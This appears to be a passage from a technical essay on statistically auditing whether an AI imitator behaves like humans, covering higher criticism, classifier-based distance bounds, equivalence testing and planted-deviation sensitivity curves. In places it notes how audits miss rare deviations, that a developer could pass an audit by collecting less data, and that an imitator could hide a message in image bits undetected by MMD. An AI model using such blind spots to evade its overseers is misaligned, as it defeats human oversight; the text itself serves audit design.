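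HC detects deviations everywhere above the boundary without knowing how rare or how large they are. In an audit, however, the human distribution is also unknown. Huang analyses a two-sample version for this case. Let a(t) be the share of the m demonstrations with scores above t, b(t) the share of the n rollouts, and c(t) the share of all the episodes together. The statistic is

HC = max over t of √( mn/(m + n) ) × (b(t) − a(t)) / √( c(t)(1 − c(t)) ).

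Huang shows that, for the normal scores above and some other bell-shaped distributions, this test reaches the same boundary as the best test when the human distribution is known, if the sample sizes grow in proportion to each other. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so the classifier doesn't need to output accurate probabilities.

Standard rank tests do much worse. The Mann–Whitney test of AUC has no power if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n. In the thrown-blocks example, even if every episode with a throw outranks every episode without one, the AUC is only 0.5005 and the test needs about 4 million episodes from each side. AUC is a reasonable default for common differences but not for rare ones.

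Searching every threshold raises the number of hits an auditor needs. Five hits against none give a two-sample HC of only √5, or 2.2, and by the critical values above, the auditor would need roughly ten hits. Counting hits at one threshold chosen in advance is better for deviations that no human would produce, while HC is better when the deviations might overlap with human behaviour.

*Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts the idea to counts in many categories, such as how often two writers use each word. An imitator might overuse a few words out of thousands, each by too little to be significant alone. The test calculates a p-value for each word from its counts in the two samples, then applies HC to the p-values. When every count is large, the boundary for r is twice what it would be if the human frequencies were known, because the human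 counts also vary by chance.

All these methods except the last reduce each episode to a single score. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, warns that this can discard information that the test needs. The likelihood ratio G(x)/P(x) is the natural choice of score, and under certain conditions HC is optimal with it. An ideal audit classifier ranks episodes in exactly this order, even though nobody has told it which rollouts are deviant, because

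Q(x)/P(x) = 1 − ε + εG(x)/P(x),

which rises with G(x)/P(x). A real classifier has to learn the order from examples.

### Learning from a few deviant examples

So far, we have assumed that the classifier can already recognize a throw, but a newly trained classifier has to learn this from its training data. If it trains on 6,700 rollouts and 6,700 demonstrations, only about seven episodes will contain a throw, all of them rollouts. Suppose the recordings also have 1,000 irrelevant features, such as a particular flicker of the light, that each appear in seven training episodes. The chance that all seven are rollouts is 1 in 128, so about eight of these features will distinguish rollouts from demonstrations in the training data as well as throwing a block does.

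A classifier that flags all nine features will flag about 35 rollouts and 28 demonstrations in a test set of the same size, too small a difference to be evidence of a deviation. With twenty training examples of each feature, the chance that an irrelevant feature appears only in rollouts falls to about one in a million. But collecting twenty throws takes 20,000 training rollouts, three times as many as the test needs.

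Physics experiments suggest that the problem is worse when the deviations overlap with ordinary events. Chakravarti and colleagues used simulated particle collisions, with the Higgs boson as the deviation. They trained a classifier on about 20,000 background events and 20,000 mixed events, and tested it on 20,000 of each. For comparison, they trained another classifier on 20,000 labelled examples of the Higgs signal. The table shows the results for one test of each kind, with a target false-alarm rate of 5% and 50 runs at each signal share.

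| Share of signal in the mixed events | Signal events in training | Detected without labelled examples | Detected with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 98% | 92% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 32% | 92% |
| 3% | 600 | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 200 | 4% | 24% |
| 0% | 0 | 2% | 12% |

Even with 1,000 signal events in training and another 1,000 in testing, the ordinary classifier usually missed the signal. Retraining it after every shuffle of the labels raised the power to 56% at a signal share of 5%, but made little difference at lower shares. Labelled examples helped a lot, although the bottom row suggests that the test using them gave too many false alarms. Chakravarti and colleagues split the data about evenly so that there would be enough signal events both to learn from in training and to count in testing.

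Other methods have similar limits. *Residual ANODE* (2023) describes a detector that could not find a signal when the data contained fewer than about 200 signal events. According to *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning* (2020), the effective amount of training data is proportional to the number of signal events times the difference between the signal's shares in the two samples. For an audit of n episodes with deviation rate ε, this product is nε × ε, so halving the deviation rate cuts the effective training data to a quarter.

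A common difference between the samples can also prevent the classifier from learning a rare one. Amram and colleagues point out that if the ordinary events in the two samples don't match exactly, the mismatch usually dominates training. An imitator that steers slightly too smoothly in every episode and drives on the pavement once in a thousand episodes will probably fail an audit because of the steering. Even if the auditor thinks the steering difference is harmless, it would be wise to smooth the human steering in the same way, if possible, and rerun the audit to see what else the classifier finds.

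### Making rare deviations easier to find

The easiest remedy is a stricter threshold. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables* (2025) reports that selecting only the highest-scoring events could raise a signal from 2 standard deviations or less to 5, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics. But a threshold can be too strict. *Comparing Weak- and Unsupervised Methods for Resonant Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes a detector that scored some ordinary events higher than the signal, so a very strict threshold would have removed the signal entirely. The paper recommends the threshold that gives the largest share of signal among the selected events. An auditor has to choose that threshold on data that the final test doesn't use, or correct for having tried many thresholds, as higher criticism does.

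A person can also review the rollouts with the highest scores. Suppose 100,000 rollouts contain 100 deviations, and the classifier puts half of these among its top 1,000. A reviewer who watches those 1,000 will see a deviation in one episode out of twenty instead of one in a thousand. Mixing in unlabelled human episodes would show whether the reviewer also finds human behaviour suspicious. Once the reviewer has found a pattern, the auditor can write a rule for it and count hits on new episodes. This test requires no further classifier training, and five hits in the imitator's episodes with none in the human ones are enough to detect a difference.

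If there are too few deviations to learn from, the auditor can train a model on demonstrations alone and flag the rollouts to which it assigns low probability. Amram and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this approach. First, which episodes count as improbable depends on how the auditor represents them. Rescaling a measurement can turn a low-density region into a high-density one, whereas it leaves the ratio of two densities unchanged. Second, many of these models score complicated examples as more unusual. One kind of model could detect complex particle jets after training on simple ones, but struggled to detect simple jets after training on complex ones. The auditor might therefore fail to flag a simulated fly that freezes, because standing still is simple.

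Guessing the deviation in advance helps only if the guess is right. When Chakravarti and colleagues altered one variable in the Higgs signal, classifiers trained on labelled examples of the original signal failed to detect the altered one, but classifiers trained without such examples still could. Amram and colleagues write that no test has power against every possible difference, which is another reason to use a varied set of classifiers.

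### Rare human behaviour that the imitator lacks

The imitator may also fail to do something that humans do occasionally, such as stopping to help at an accident. The human distribution is then the mixture, P = (1 − ε)Q + εH, where H is the distribution of the missing behaviour. With equal samples the numbers are the same as before, but the five hits are now human demonstrations. An auditor who wants to detect both kinds of difference needs six hits, and about 7,900 episodes each from the humans and the imitator.

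Extra rollouts help much more in this case. With twenty rollouts for every demonstration, a flagged episode has a 1 in 21 chance of being human under the null hypothesis, so a single flagged human episode is significant. For a behaviour that occurs in one human episode out of 1,000, about 1,600 demonstrations and 32,000 rollouts give 80% power. Finding an added behaviour with the same ratio of rollouts to demonstrations takes about 3,400 demonstrations.

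Very rare behaviours are easier to detect when the imitator overproduces them than when it omits them. If humans do something once in 10,000 episodes, a sample of 6,700 demonstrations will probably not contain it, so its absence from the rollouts isn't evidence that the imitator differs from humans. An imitator that did the same thing ten times as often would do it about seven times in 6,700 rollouts. Donoho and Kipnis find the same asymmetry in their frequency tables when most counts are low, because a count can rise a long way but can't fall below zero.

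When an imitator omits rare behaviour, a classifier trained on too few episodes can do worse than chance at telling it from humans. In an example adapted from Gerber and colleagues, half of human episodes are spread evenly over 1,000 common types of behaviour and the other half over 2,000 rarer types. The imitator produces only the common types, so the total variation distance is 0.5. Suppose the classifier trains on up to 600 episodes from each side and labels a type as human if it appeared more often among the demonstrations, and as the imitator's otherwise. This rule does worse than chance on average because about half of the types it learns from the demonstrations are common, and the imitator produces each of those twice as often as humans do. The opposite rule, which labels a type as the imitator's if it appeared more often among the rollouts and as human otherwise, does better than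 chance. Gerber and colleagues try both rules on held-out data and keep the better one.

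## What a failed detection says about the size of the difference

Suppose an audit classifier labels 2,012 of 4,000 independent held-out episodes correctly. Its accuracy is 0.503 and the p-value is about 0.35, so the audit has found no difference. This result sets an upper limit only on the part of the difference that this classifier can detect, so it doesn't establish that the imitator is close to the human.

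### What the accuracy limits

The standard deviation of the accuracy is about 0.0079, so with 95% confidence the classifier's true accuracy is below 0.503 + 1.645 × 0.0079, or 0.516. If no classifier could exceed that accuracy, the total variation distance would be at most 2 × 0.016 = 0.032. But another classifier might do much better. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, note that a trained classifier's advantage over chance measures only the discrepancy that classifier can detect.

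The difference a classifier fails to detect may be as large as a difference can be. In the signal-and-turn example, the human always signals in the direction of the turn. Suppose the imitator always signals in the opposite direction. A classifier that sees one action at a time still has a true accuracy of 0.5 and could easily score 0.503. Yet the signal and turn together identify the imitator in every episode, so the distance is 1.

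The limit of 0.516 also relies on the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lu and colleagues use for their confidence bounds, holds for any number of independent episodes. It gives a limit of 0.522, so the visible difference could be up to 0.045. Both limits apply only to the classifier that was tested, because retraining on other episodes or from other random weights would produce a classifier with a different true accuracy.

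### Lower bounds from any classifier

A classifier's results can always support a statement of the form "the distance is at least this much". Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, define such a bound as a number λ̂, calculated from the data, that exceeds the true distance with probability at most α. Their simplest version uses the share a of held-out demonstrations and the share b of held-out rollouts that the classifier labels correctly. For α = 5%, it is

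λ̂ = a + b − 1 − 1.645 × (standard error of a + b),

or zero if this is negative. In the audit above, a + b − 1 is 0.006 and the last term is 0.026, so the bound is zero. Zero is a valid lower bound for every imitator, good or bad.

Michel and Näf show that this version of the test can miss a difference that the classifier has learned. They drew 10,000 examples from a normal distribution with twelve measurements, and 10,000 from a mixture in which 1% of examples had two of the measurements shifted by 3. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell the two sets apart. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it labelled 4,879 of the ordinary examples and 4,850 of the mixed ones as coming from the mixture. With a cutoff of 0.7, it labelled 13 ordinary examples and 75 mixed ones that way, a gap that is very unlikely to arise by chance.

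Michel and Näf's second method searches every cutoff and, like higher criticism, corrects for the search. It sorts the held-out episodes by score and, for every z, counts how many of the first z are human. If the distance is zero, this count behaves like the number of red balls among z balls drawn from an urn. If the distance is λ, roughly a fraction λ of each sample can be anywhere in the ranking, while the rest behaves like balls from the urn. The bound is the smallest λ that could explain the counts at every z.

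In the example, the first method gives a bound of zero and this one gives 0.0022, which is less than a quarter of the true distance. The true distance is about 0.0097, just under the deviation rate of 1%. In large samples, this method's bound approaches the true distance if the classifier's accuracy at some cutoff approaches the best possible. Otherwise, the bound approaches the smaller distance that the classifier's scores preserve.

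### How far a classifier falls short

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, propose a "fidelity auditor" for synthetic data that uses twice the classifier's advantage as an estimate of the distance. They give an exact expression for its shortfall:

TV(P, Q) − estimate = 2 × excess risk.

The excess risk is the classifier's true error rate minus the error rate of the best possible classifier. If a classifier's true accuracy is 0.503 and the best possible is 0.60, the excess risk is 0.097. The estimated distance is 0.006 and the true distance is 0.2, so the estimate is too low by 0.194, which is twice the excess risk. The auditor can measure the 0.503 but not the 0.60, so working out how good the classifier is is as hard as working out how different the imitator is.

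Tao and colleagues answer it for some simple families of distributions. Their main theorem assumes that both samples come from normal distributions. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a quadratic function of the measurements, so a logistic classifier that receives every measurement, every square and every product of two measurements can represent the best possible rule. With p measurements, it has d = (p + 1)(p + 2)/2 inputs. The theorem also needs a low-noise condition. If η(x) is the probability that episode x is real, there must be constants C and γ such that

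probability that |η(x) − ½| ≤ t is at most C × t^γ, for every t > 0.

If few episodes are almost equally likely to have come from a human or the imitator, the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as (d log n / n)^((γ+1)/(γ+2)), where n is the number of training examples of each kind.

This condition is hardest to meet when the imitator is good. Almost every episode is then about equally likely to have come from the human or the imitator, so the constant C has to be large and the guarantee is weak. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with means μ and −μ, the bound on the shortfall grows as μ^(−1/3) as μ approaches 0. The actual shortfall can't exceed the distance, so it is small when the distance is small, but an auditor who already knew the distance was small would not need the bound.

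Outside the normal case, the estimate depends heavily on the classifier's input. Tao and colleagues applied their method to images of handwritten digits from a generator at three stages of training. They summarised each image either with a pretrained network, ResNet18, or with random combinations of its pixels.

| Input to the classifier | 100 passes through the data | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
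| 20 numbers from ResNet18 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 numbers from ResNet18 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 35 random combinations of pixels | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

All three inputs put the stages in the right order, which is what the researchers wanted to show, but their distance estimates for the same images differ by a factor of more than three. A summary can hide a difference between two sets of images but can't create one, so the true distance after 500 passes is at least 0.54, sampling error aside. An auditor who had tried only ResNet18 would have put it below 0.2. Noise also hides differences. In simulations with normal data, the method's average error rose from 0.003 to 0.494 as the researchers added more noise.

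Tao and colleagues write that if no classifier yields a large lower bound, the synthetic data can "intuitively" count as similar to the real data. That is true when every possible classifier is considered, but an auditor has tried only a handful, so their failure to find a large lower bound doesn't establish that the data are similar.

### Why a p-value is not a similarity score

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) points out that failing to reject P = Q gives no probabilistic guarantee that P equals Q, since the test may lack power. If a classifier's true accuracy is 0.51, the test will miss the difference in 88% of audits with 500 held-out episodes but in almost none with 100,000. A developer can therefore make the same imitator more likely to pass by collecting less data.

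Plentiful data create the opposite problem. Michel and Näf recall Jerome Friedman's warning that two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so a flexible enough classifier with enough data will always reject the hypothesis that they do. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish road-test recordings of a single version of a self-driving system. Average accuracy was 53.3% for recordings from different weeks in the same region and 66.5% for recordings from different regions. With 20,000 test recordings, a typical number in their experiments, 53.3% is more than nine standard deviations above chance. Because the driving software was the same throughout, the classifiers were detecting changes in routes and traffic. An imitator that differed from a human driver only as much as this system differs from itself a week later would therefore fail any large test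 of exact equality.

Ranking imitators by p-value can put them in the wrong order, because the p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample. A classifier that labels 110 of 200 episodes correctly has a p-value of about 0.09. One that labels 201,200 of 400,000 correctly has a p-value below 0.0001, even though its accuracy is 50.3% instead of 55%. A higher p-value doesn't show a closer match either. If the imitator is perfect, all p-values are about equally likely, so 0.9 is no better a result than 0.2.

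The number of shuffles in a permutation test also limits how small the p-value can be. With 80 shuffles, the minimum is 1/81, or 0.012. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, two classifiers with accuracies of 0.531 and 0.649 both had a p-value of 0.012, though their accuracies imply distances of at least about 0.06 and 0.30.

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, nevertheless used a p-value to score how humanlike video-game characters were. They cut recordings of players and artificial agents into short paths and measured the distance between two sets of paths with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of paths within each set with their similarity across the sets. An earlier test of this kind had given p-values that were almost always zero, so it couldn't rank anything. Colbert and Saeedi made theirs less sensitive on purpose:

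1. Draw a fixed number of paths from the human and from the agent, calculate the distance between them, and repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Find the value that a chosen share α of these distances fall below.
3. Mix all the paths together, draw pairs of samples from the mixture, and calculate 1,000 more distances.
4. Report the share of the distances in step 3 that exceed the value from step 2.

For identical distributions, the score settles near 1 − α, whereas an ordinary p-value would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score therefore depends on α as well as on the number of paths in each draw. In a test on normal distributions with 128 measurements, each shifted by 0.06, the total variation distance was about 0.27, and the score was 48.6% with α at 0.10 and 8.5% with α at 0.50.

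In a maze game, two human players scored 70.1% when compared with each other, using paths of four time steps and an α of 0.10. An agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 74.2% against both players together. By these scores, the agent was more like people than people are like each other, even though its play differed from the two players' in ways that paths of four steps hardly show. It took 288 steps per segment of the maze, while they took 190 and 222, and it fell off the map 0.18 times per maze, while they fell 0.03 and 0 times. The comparison was also uneven, because an agent can resemble a mixture of two people more closely than either person resembles the other.

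The score ranked agents sensibly when the settings were the same for every agent. On Devlin's game recordings, it gave 90.5% for two random halves of the human data, 19.6% for the agent that human judges had found more humanlike, and 8.6% for the other agent. But the distance would have ranked them just as well, and its name doesn't suggest a probability.

### Testing for closeness

To get evidence that the imitator is close to human, the auditor can use equivalence testing, which reverses the usual hypotheses. The auditor chooses a measure of distance D and a margin θ, and the null hypothesis is that D is at least θ. Rejecting it is evidence that D is less than θ. Drug regulators use such tests to check that a cheaper drug works like an existing one. Tolerant testing keeps closeness as the null hypothesis but allows for small differences.

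| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | D = 0 | The imitator differs from the human |
| Tolerant | D ≤ θ | The imitator differs by more than θ |
| Equivalence | D ≥ θ | The imitator differs by less than θ |

In all three, a failure to reject may just mean that there were too few episodes.

The simplest equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to show that a quantity isn't too high and one to show that it isn't too low. Suppose the auditor decides beforehand that a true accuracy between 0.48 and 0.52 is close enough. With an accuracy of 0.503 on 4,000 episodes, the one-sided 95% limits are 0.490 and 0.516. Both are inside the range, so the imitator passes. With the same accuracy on 1,000 episodes, the limits are 0.477 and 0.529. Both are outside the range, so the imitator doesn't pass. This is an improvement because it gives the developer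 a reason to collect more data instead of less. But the test still establishes closeness only as measured by one classifier, and the imitator that always signals the wrong way would pass it.

Liu and Gandy's tests compare whole distributions without a classifier, using MMD as the distance D. With suitable settings, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. One version relies on a normal approximation and can declare equivalence far too often when the margin is small. The other resamples the data, which controls this error in small samples, but it has less power.

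Neither version limits total variation distance, because two distributions can be very close in MMD and far apart in total variation. For example, if an imitator hid a message in the lowest-order bits of every picture, the total variation distance could be almost 1, while MMD with common settings would hardly change. Liu and Gandy also suggest choosing the margin from the data, as the smallest difference for which the test reaches a given power. That suits a researcher who has no other basis for a margin. A safety audit should base the margin on how much harm a difference of that size would allow, even if the available data are then too limited to show that the distributions are that close.

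Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, study tolerant tests, which ignore small differences, for cases such as particle physics, where the simulator that represents known physics is slightly wrong. An auditor might similarly want to ignore the week-to-week changes that Lu and colleagues found. Kania and colleagues show that a test with a small tolerance can need no more data than a test of exact equality. As the tolerance grows, the test loses power, until the problem becomes as hard as estimating the distance. The amount of tolerance possible without extra data depends on the statistic. For d measurements with normal errors, the sum of squares and the sum of absolute values work equally well for testing exact equality, but the sum of absolute values tolerates a mismatch larger by a factor of d^(1/4), which is ten when there are 10,000 measurements.

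Chen and Lei build a tolerance δ into their classifier test. They measure distance by how far the best possible AUC exceeds 0.5, and reject when the audit classifier's AUC is significantly above 0.5 + δ. Instead of fixing δ, the auditor can report the smallest tolerance at which the test doesn't reject. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, this is

δ_min = AUC − 0.5 − 1.645 × (standard error of the AUC),

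or zero if that is negative. They applied it to three models that label handwritten digits:

| Model | Accuracy at labelling digits | δ_min |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.15 |
| Random forest | 95% | 0.12 |
| XGBoost | 95% | 0.014 |

The last two models make the same number of mistakes, but according to the test, the random forest's probabilities are much further from the real distribution of labels. An audit that measured only how well an imitator does its task would miss this kind of difference.

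A small δ_min can come from a weak audit classifier as well as from a good model, because δ_min is a lower confidence bound. Chen and Lei read a smaller δ_min as a sign of a better model, but their analysis shows that the bound can fall below the true difference by up to twice the error in the classifier's estimate of the likelihood ratio, even with unlimited test data. In the digit experiment, the audit classifier and the model it audited were both XGBoost models, so the classifier may miss the same patterns that the model misses. If it does, 0.014 makes the model look better than it is.

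### What closeness costs without assumptions

An auditor might hope to avoid all this by using a test that assumes nothing about the behaviour. Such tests exist for episodes with a finite number k of possible forms. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, and Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, give the number of episodes that any such test needs in the worst case. To tell an identical imitator from one at a distance of at least ε, it is about

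k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + k^(1/2)/ε².

Suppose there are k possible outcomes. For a fixed ε, it takes about k/log k samples to distinguish an imitator whose distance from human behavior is at most ε/2 from one whose distance is at least ε. This number grows as 1/ε². The formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only a rough scale. The next table applies them to an imitator that chooses among ten actions at each step, with ε = 0.1.

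| Steps | Possible episodes | To detect a difference | To certify closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 78,000 | 870,000 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

Even with short episodes of twenty steps, a thousand people each recording one episode per second would need about 15,000 years to collect enough to detect a difference. Certifying that the difference is small would take several hundred thousand times longer.

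The test that Canonne and colleagues analyse shows where these numbers come from. It counts how often each possible episode i appears in the two samples, as X and Y, and adds up

(X − Y)² − X − Y

over all the episodes, with weights. An episode that appears once in one sample and never in the other contributes (1 − 0)² − 1 − 0, which is zero. If all 10²⁰ sequences are equally likely, a million recorded episodes will almost certainly all be different, and the total will be exactly zero whatever the imitator does. The test learns something only when an episode recurs.

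Allowing for a small mismatch is also hard. Canonne and colleagues find that the number of extra samples needed for a tolerance ε₁ depends on ε₁/ε², not on ε₁/ε as one might expect. For twenty steps, the number of episodes that is enough for detection allows a tolerance of only about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

These figures are for the worst case, and people repeat themselves far more than the worst case assumes. If a driver used only a few thousand of the possible sequences, episodes would recur often and the audit would need far fewer of them. Canonne and colleagues prove that when the human distribution is known, the number of samples needed depends on how widely that distribution spreads its probability, not on k. But an auditor who relies on this result is already assuming something about how the human behaves.

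Stronger assumptions reduce the amount of data needed even further. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a result for Bayesian networks, models in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. If two such networks are far apart overall, some small group of variables must also differ noticeably, so it is enough to test the small groups. The amount of data needed to detect a difference then grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, instead of exponentially. If each of the twenty actions depends only on the one before it, the auditor has to compare 100 possible pairs of actions at each of nineteen places, which is easily feasible. The auditor can also set an upper limit on the distance, because it is at most the sum of the average differences in behaviour at each step. But if the driver turns back because of a junction missed ten steps earlier, the assumption is false,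 and the true distance may exceed the limit.

A neural network makes assumptions of this kind without stating them. Its inputs and architecture determine which new episodes it treats as similar to those it trained on, and this is why it can learn from a few thousand episodes that never recur. To turn its failure into an upper limit on the distance, the auditor needs one more fact: the share c of the distance that this classifier, with this much training, would have picked up. If twice its true advantage is at least c times the distance, the audit with an accuracy of 0.503 implies that

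TV(P, Q) ≤ 0.032/c.

The limit is 0.064 if c = 0.5 and 0.32 if c = 0.1, and there is no limit if c is below 0.032. The auditor cannot infer c from the held-out accuracy, and can estimate it only for particular kinds of difference, by planting them in human behaviour and measuring how much of each the classifier finds.

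## Measuring what the audit can find by planting deviations

An auditor can measure how much an audit misses by planting differences of known size. Suppose the auditor alters 10% of the episodes in one of two human samples so that they contain something no human does. The total variation distance between the samples is then about 0.10. If newly trained classifiers have an average true accuracy of 0.53 on them, twice their advantage over chance is 0.06, so they detect 60% of the distance. Setting c = 0.6 in the previous section's limit of 0.032/c gives about 0.053. This limit applies to the imitator only if its real difference from humans is at least as easy to detect as the planted one.

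### Building a sensitivity curve

The procedure repeats the whole audit many times:

1. Divide the human episodes at random into two sets, keeping each person's episodes together.
2. Choose a deviation, a strength and a rate, and add the deviation to that share of the second set.
3. Run the audit on the two sets, including training a new classifier, and record whether it reports a difference.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and new starting weights. The share of runs that report a difference is the audit's sensitivity to this deviation.
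5. Do the same for other strengths and rates, including a rate of zero, and plot the results.

Sensitivity is power that is measured instead of calculated. When no deviations are planted, it should equal the false-alarm rate. Every run has to train a classifier from scratch, because learning a deviation from a few examples is often the hardest part of the audit.

The earlier power formula gives the highest sensitivity the accuracy test could reach with a perfect classifier. With 2,000 held-out episodes and a deviation that no human would produce, this is 23% when the deviation occurs at a rate of 2% and 85% at a rate of 6%. If the measured sensitivity at 6% is only 40%, the classifier isn't learning the deviation well and needs more training data or better inputs. If it is close to 85%, the auditor needs more held-out episodes or a better statistic to raise it further.

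A reliable curve takes many runs. If 20 runs out of 20 detect the deviation, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 86%. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) planted noise, missing categories and other changes in 10%, 50% or 100% of a set of images. They used only five random splits, so the detection rate for any one setting could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. One of their detectors was a newly trained classifier with a held-out test, but the best detector overall compared the outputs of a network already trained to label the images.

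The curve also applies only to audits with the same sample size. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) tested one slightly imperfect generator with samples of different sizes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a generator fails if its result exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. The median result was 0.39 with 5,000 generated points, 1.93 with 10,000, 3.70 with 20,000 and 5.93 with 40,000. The same generator would therefore usually pass with 5,000 points but almost never with 40,000.

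When demonstrations are scarce, dividing them into two sets halves the number on each side and makes the audit look less sensitive than it is. One solution is to plant the deviation in some of the imitator's rollouts and compare them with unaltered rollouts, since enough of both can be generated to match the size of the real audit. The curve then measures how well the audit detects departures from the imitator's usual behaviour, which is a good substitute for departures from human behaviour only if the two are already close.

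Sensitivity can also vary a lot between subjects. Some researchers test whether companies that sell access to language models secretly answer some requests with a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) plots detection rates against the share of substituted answers and summarises each curve by the area under it. In *API-TAIL* (2026), one method with a sample size of 200 detected a 10% substitution between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the test panel. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a curve measured on one imitator applies to another. The area under a curve is also a poor summary for safety purposes, because it can be large even if the audit misses every rare deviation.

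### Choosing and hiding the deviations

The auditor should plant the kinds of deviation that would matter most if the imitator had them. For a driving imitator, these might include:

| Deviation | Example | What the auditor varies |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted caution | Not slowing down at a crossing | The share of crossings |
| Wrong timing | Braking late | The length of the delay |
| Rare non-human act | Driving along the pavement | The share of journeys |
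| Changed goal | Heading for a different destination | How far apart the destinations are |

It is often better to make the change in a simulator and let the rest of the episode follow from it than to edit a recording. If a car brakes half a second late, it stops further along the road, and everyone around it may react differently. A recording edited so that the car brakes late but stops in the usual place contains an impossible movement, and the classifier may learn to detect that instead of the late braking. The unaltered episodes should go through the same software, or the classifier may detect traces of the editing.

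The auditor shouldn't know which deviations were planted. An auditor who knows that some cars brake late may choose a classifier that takes brake pressure as input, or examine a borderline result more closely. The measured sensitivity will then overstate the sensitivity of the real audit, in which nobody knows what to look for. A colleague can prepare several numbered datasets, some with planted deviations, some with none, and one with the imitator's real rollouts. The auditor fixes the procedure beforehand and reports a result for every dataset before learning which is which.

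### Deformed data in particle physics

Physicists want to know whether fast generators can replace slow simulations of particle collisions, so they use planted deviations to compare tests. In *Refereeing the Referees*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024) deformed data in seven ways, each with an adjustable strength ε. For each test, they ran 100 comparisons at a given strength and adjusted ε until the average result just reached the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. They label this strength "95% CL", but the label refers to the false-alarm rate. A test detects a deformation of this strength in only about half of the runs, assuming that its results spread evenly around the average.

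None of these tests used a classifier. *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2025) added one that does, the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), which Cappelli's group also used. NPLM trains a classifier to estimate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and builds its test statistic from that estimate. The table shows the smallest detectable ε for three tests on a mixture of normal distributions with 20 measurements and 50,000 examples per side. The averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares each measurement separately, while the Fréchet distance compares means and covariances.

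| Deformation | Averaged KS | Fréchet distance | NPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the average of each measurement | 0.0048 | 0.058 | 0.0025 |
| Shuffle a share ε of each measurement's values | 1.00 | 0.0055 | 0.0015 |
| Add random noise to every value | 0.0075 | 0.18 | 0.037 |

The second deformation resembles the signal-and-turn example. It shuffles a measurement's values between examples, which leaves that measurement's own distribution unchanged but breaks its connection with the other measurements. The KS test can't detect this even when ε is 1 and all the values have moved. It starts to detect the deformation only when ε is slightly above 1, where the measurements also begin to be stretched. Yet the smallest shift in the averages it could detect was 12 times smaller than the smallest the Fréchet distance could, and the weakest noise was 24 times weaker. A good curve for one deviation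 may therefore be no guide to how well a test detects another.

NPLM was usually the best or second-best test, and Grossi and colleagues found no deformation that it could not detect. But it needed about five times as much noise as the KS test to detect a difference, and changing its settings changed which deformations it detected best. They chose those settings using only undeformed data, and an auditor could sensibly do the same. NPLM was also much slower, taking 6.2 seconds per test on these data compared with 0.016 for the KS test. An audit of video might take hours per run, and plotting a curve for each of four deviations at five rates, with 100 runs per rate, requires 2,000 runs.

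### Planted faults in simulated users

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted faults in simulated users. These are language models that play the human in a conversation with an AI agent that builds something, such as a website or a game. For each real session, the researchers gave the simulator a profile of the user's goal, requirements and style, and had it replay the session with a new agent. They then changed one part of the set-up and replayed the session again with the same agent and opening request. Because they changed the set-up instead of editing the transcript, the rest of the conversation could develop naturally.

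They planted ten faults. Some came from earlier research, some from failures they had seen in their own simulators, and some were basic defects that any metric should detect. The faults included pursuing a different goal, forgetting requirements, writing in another style or language, stopping early and approving broken work. The researchers then checked whether existing metrics scored the faulty replays lower than the unaltered control replays. Most of these metrics are simple statistics or ratings by language models, so the study doesn't directly measure how sensitive a newly trained classifier is.

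Two of the four existing sets of metrics, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each detected six of the ten faults. VISTA detected five and Sim2Real none. A new set by Zhou and colleagues detected all ten, but they designed it in response to the gaps in the others, so this wasn't a blind test. A set counted as detecting a fault if any one of its metrics reliably fell, which favours sets with many metrics.

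A harder test is to tell faulty replays from good ones across different sessions. The next table gives the AUC (AUROC in the study) of each set's best metric for five faults combined: changed goals, removed constraints, swapped writing styles, switched languages and users who do the agent's debugging.

| Metrics | Control replays vs faulty replays | Real users vs faulty replays |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together | 0.52 | 0.75 |
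| VISTA | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| SimulatorArena | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Both columns use the same faulty replays. The first compares them with output from the same simulator without the fault, so the planted fault is the only systematic difference. The second compares them with real people, who also differ from the simulator in ways unrelated to the fault. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the metrics mostly detect simulated users in general. Someone who saw only the second column might conclude that SimulatorArena's metric, which rates writing style, was good at detecting changed goals and forgotten requirements.

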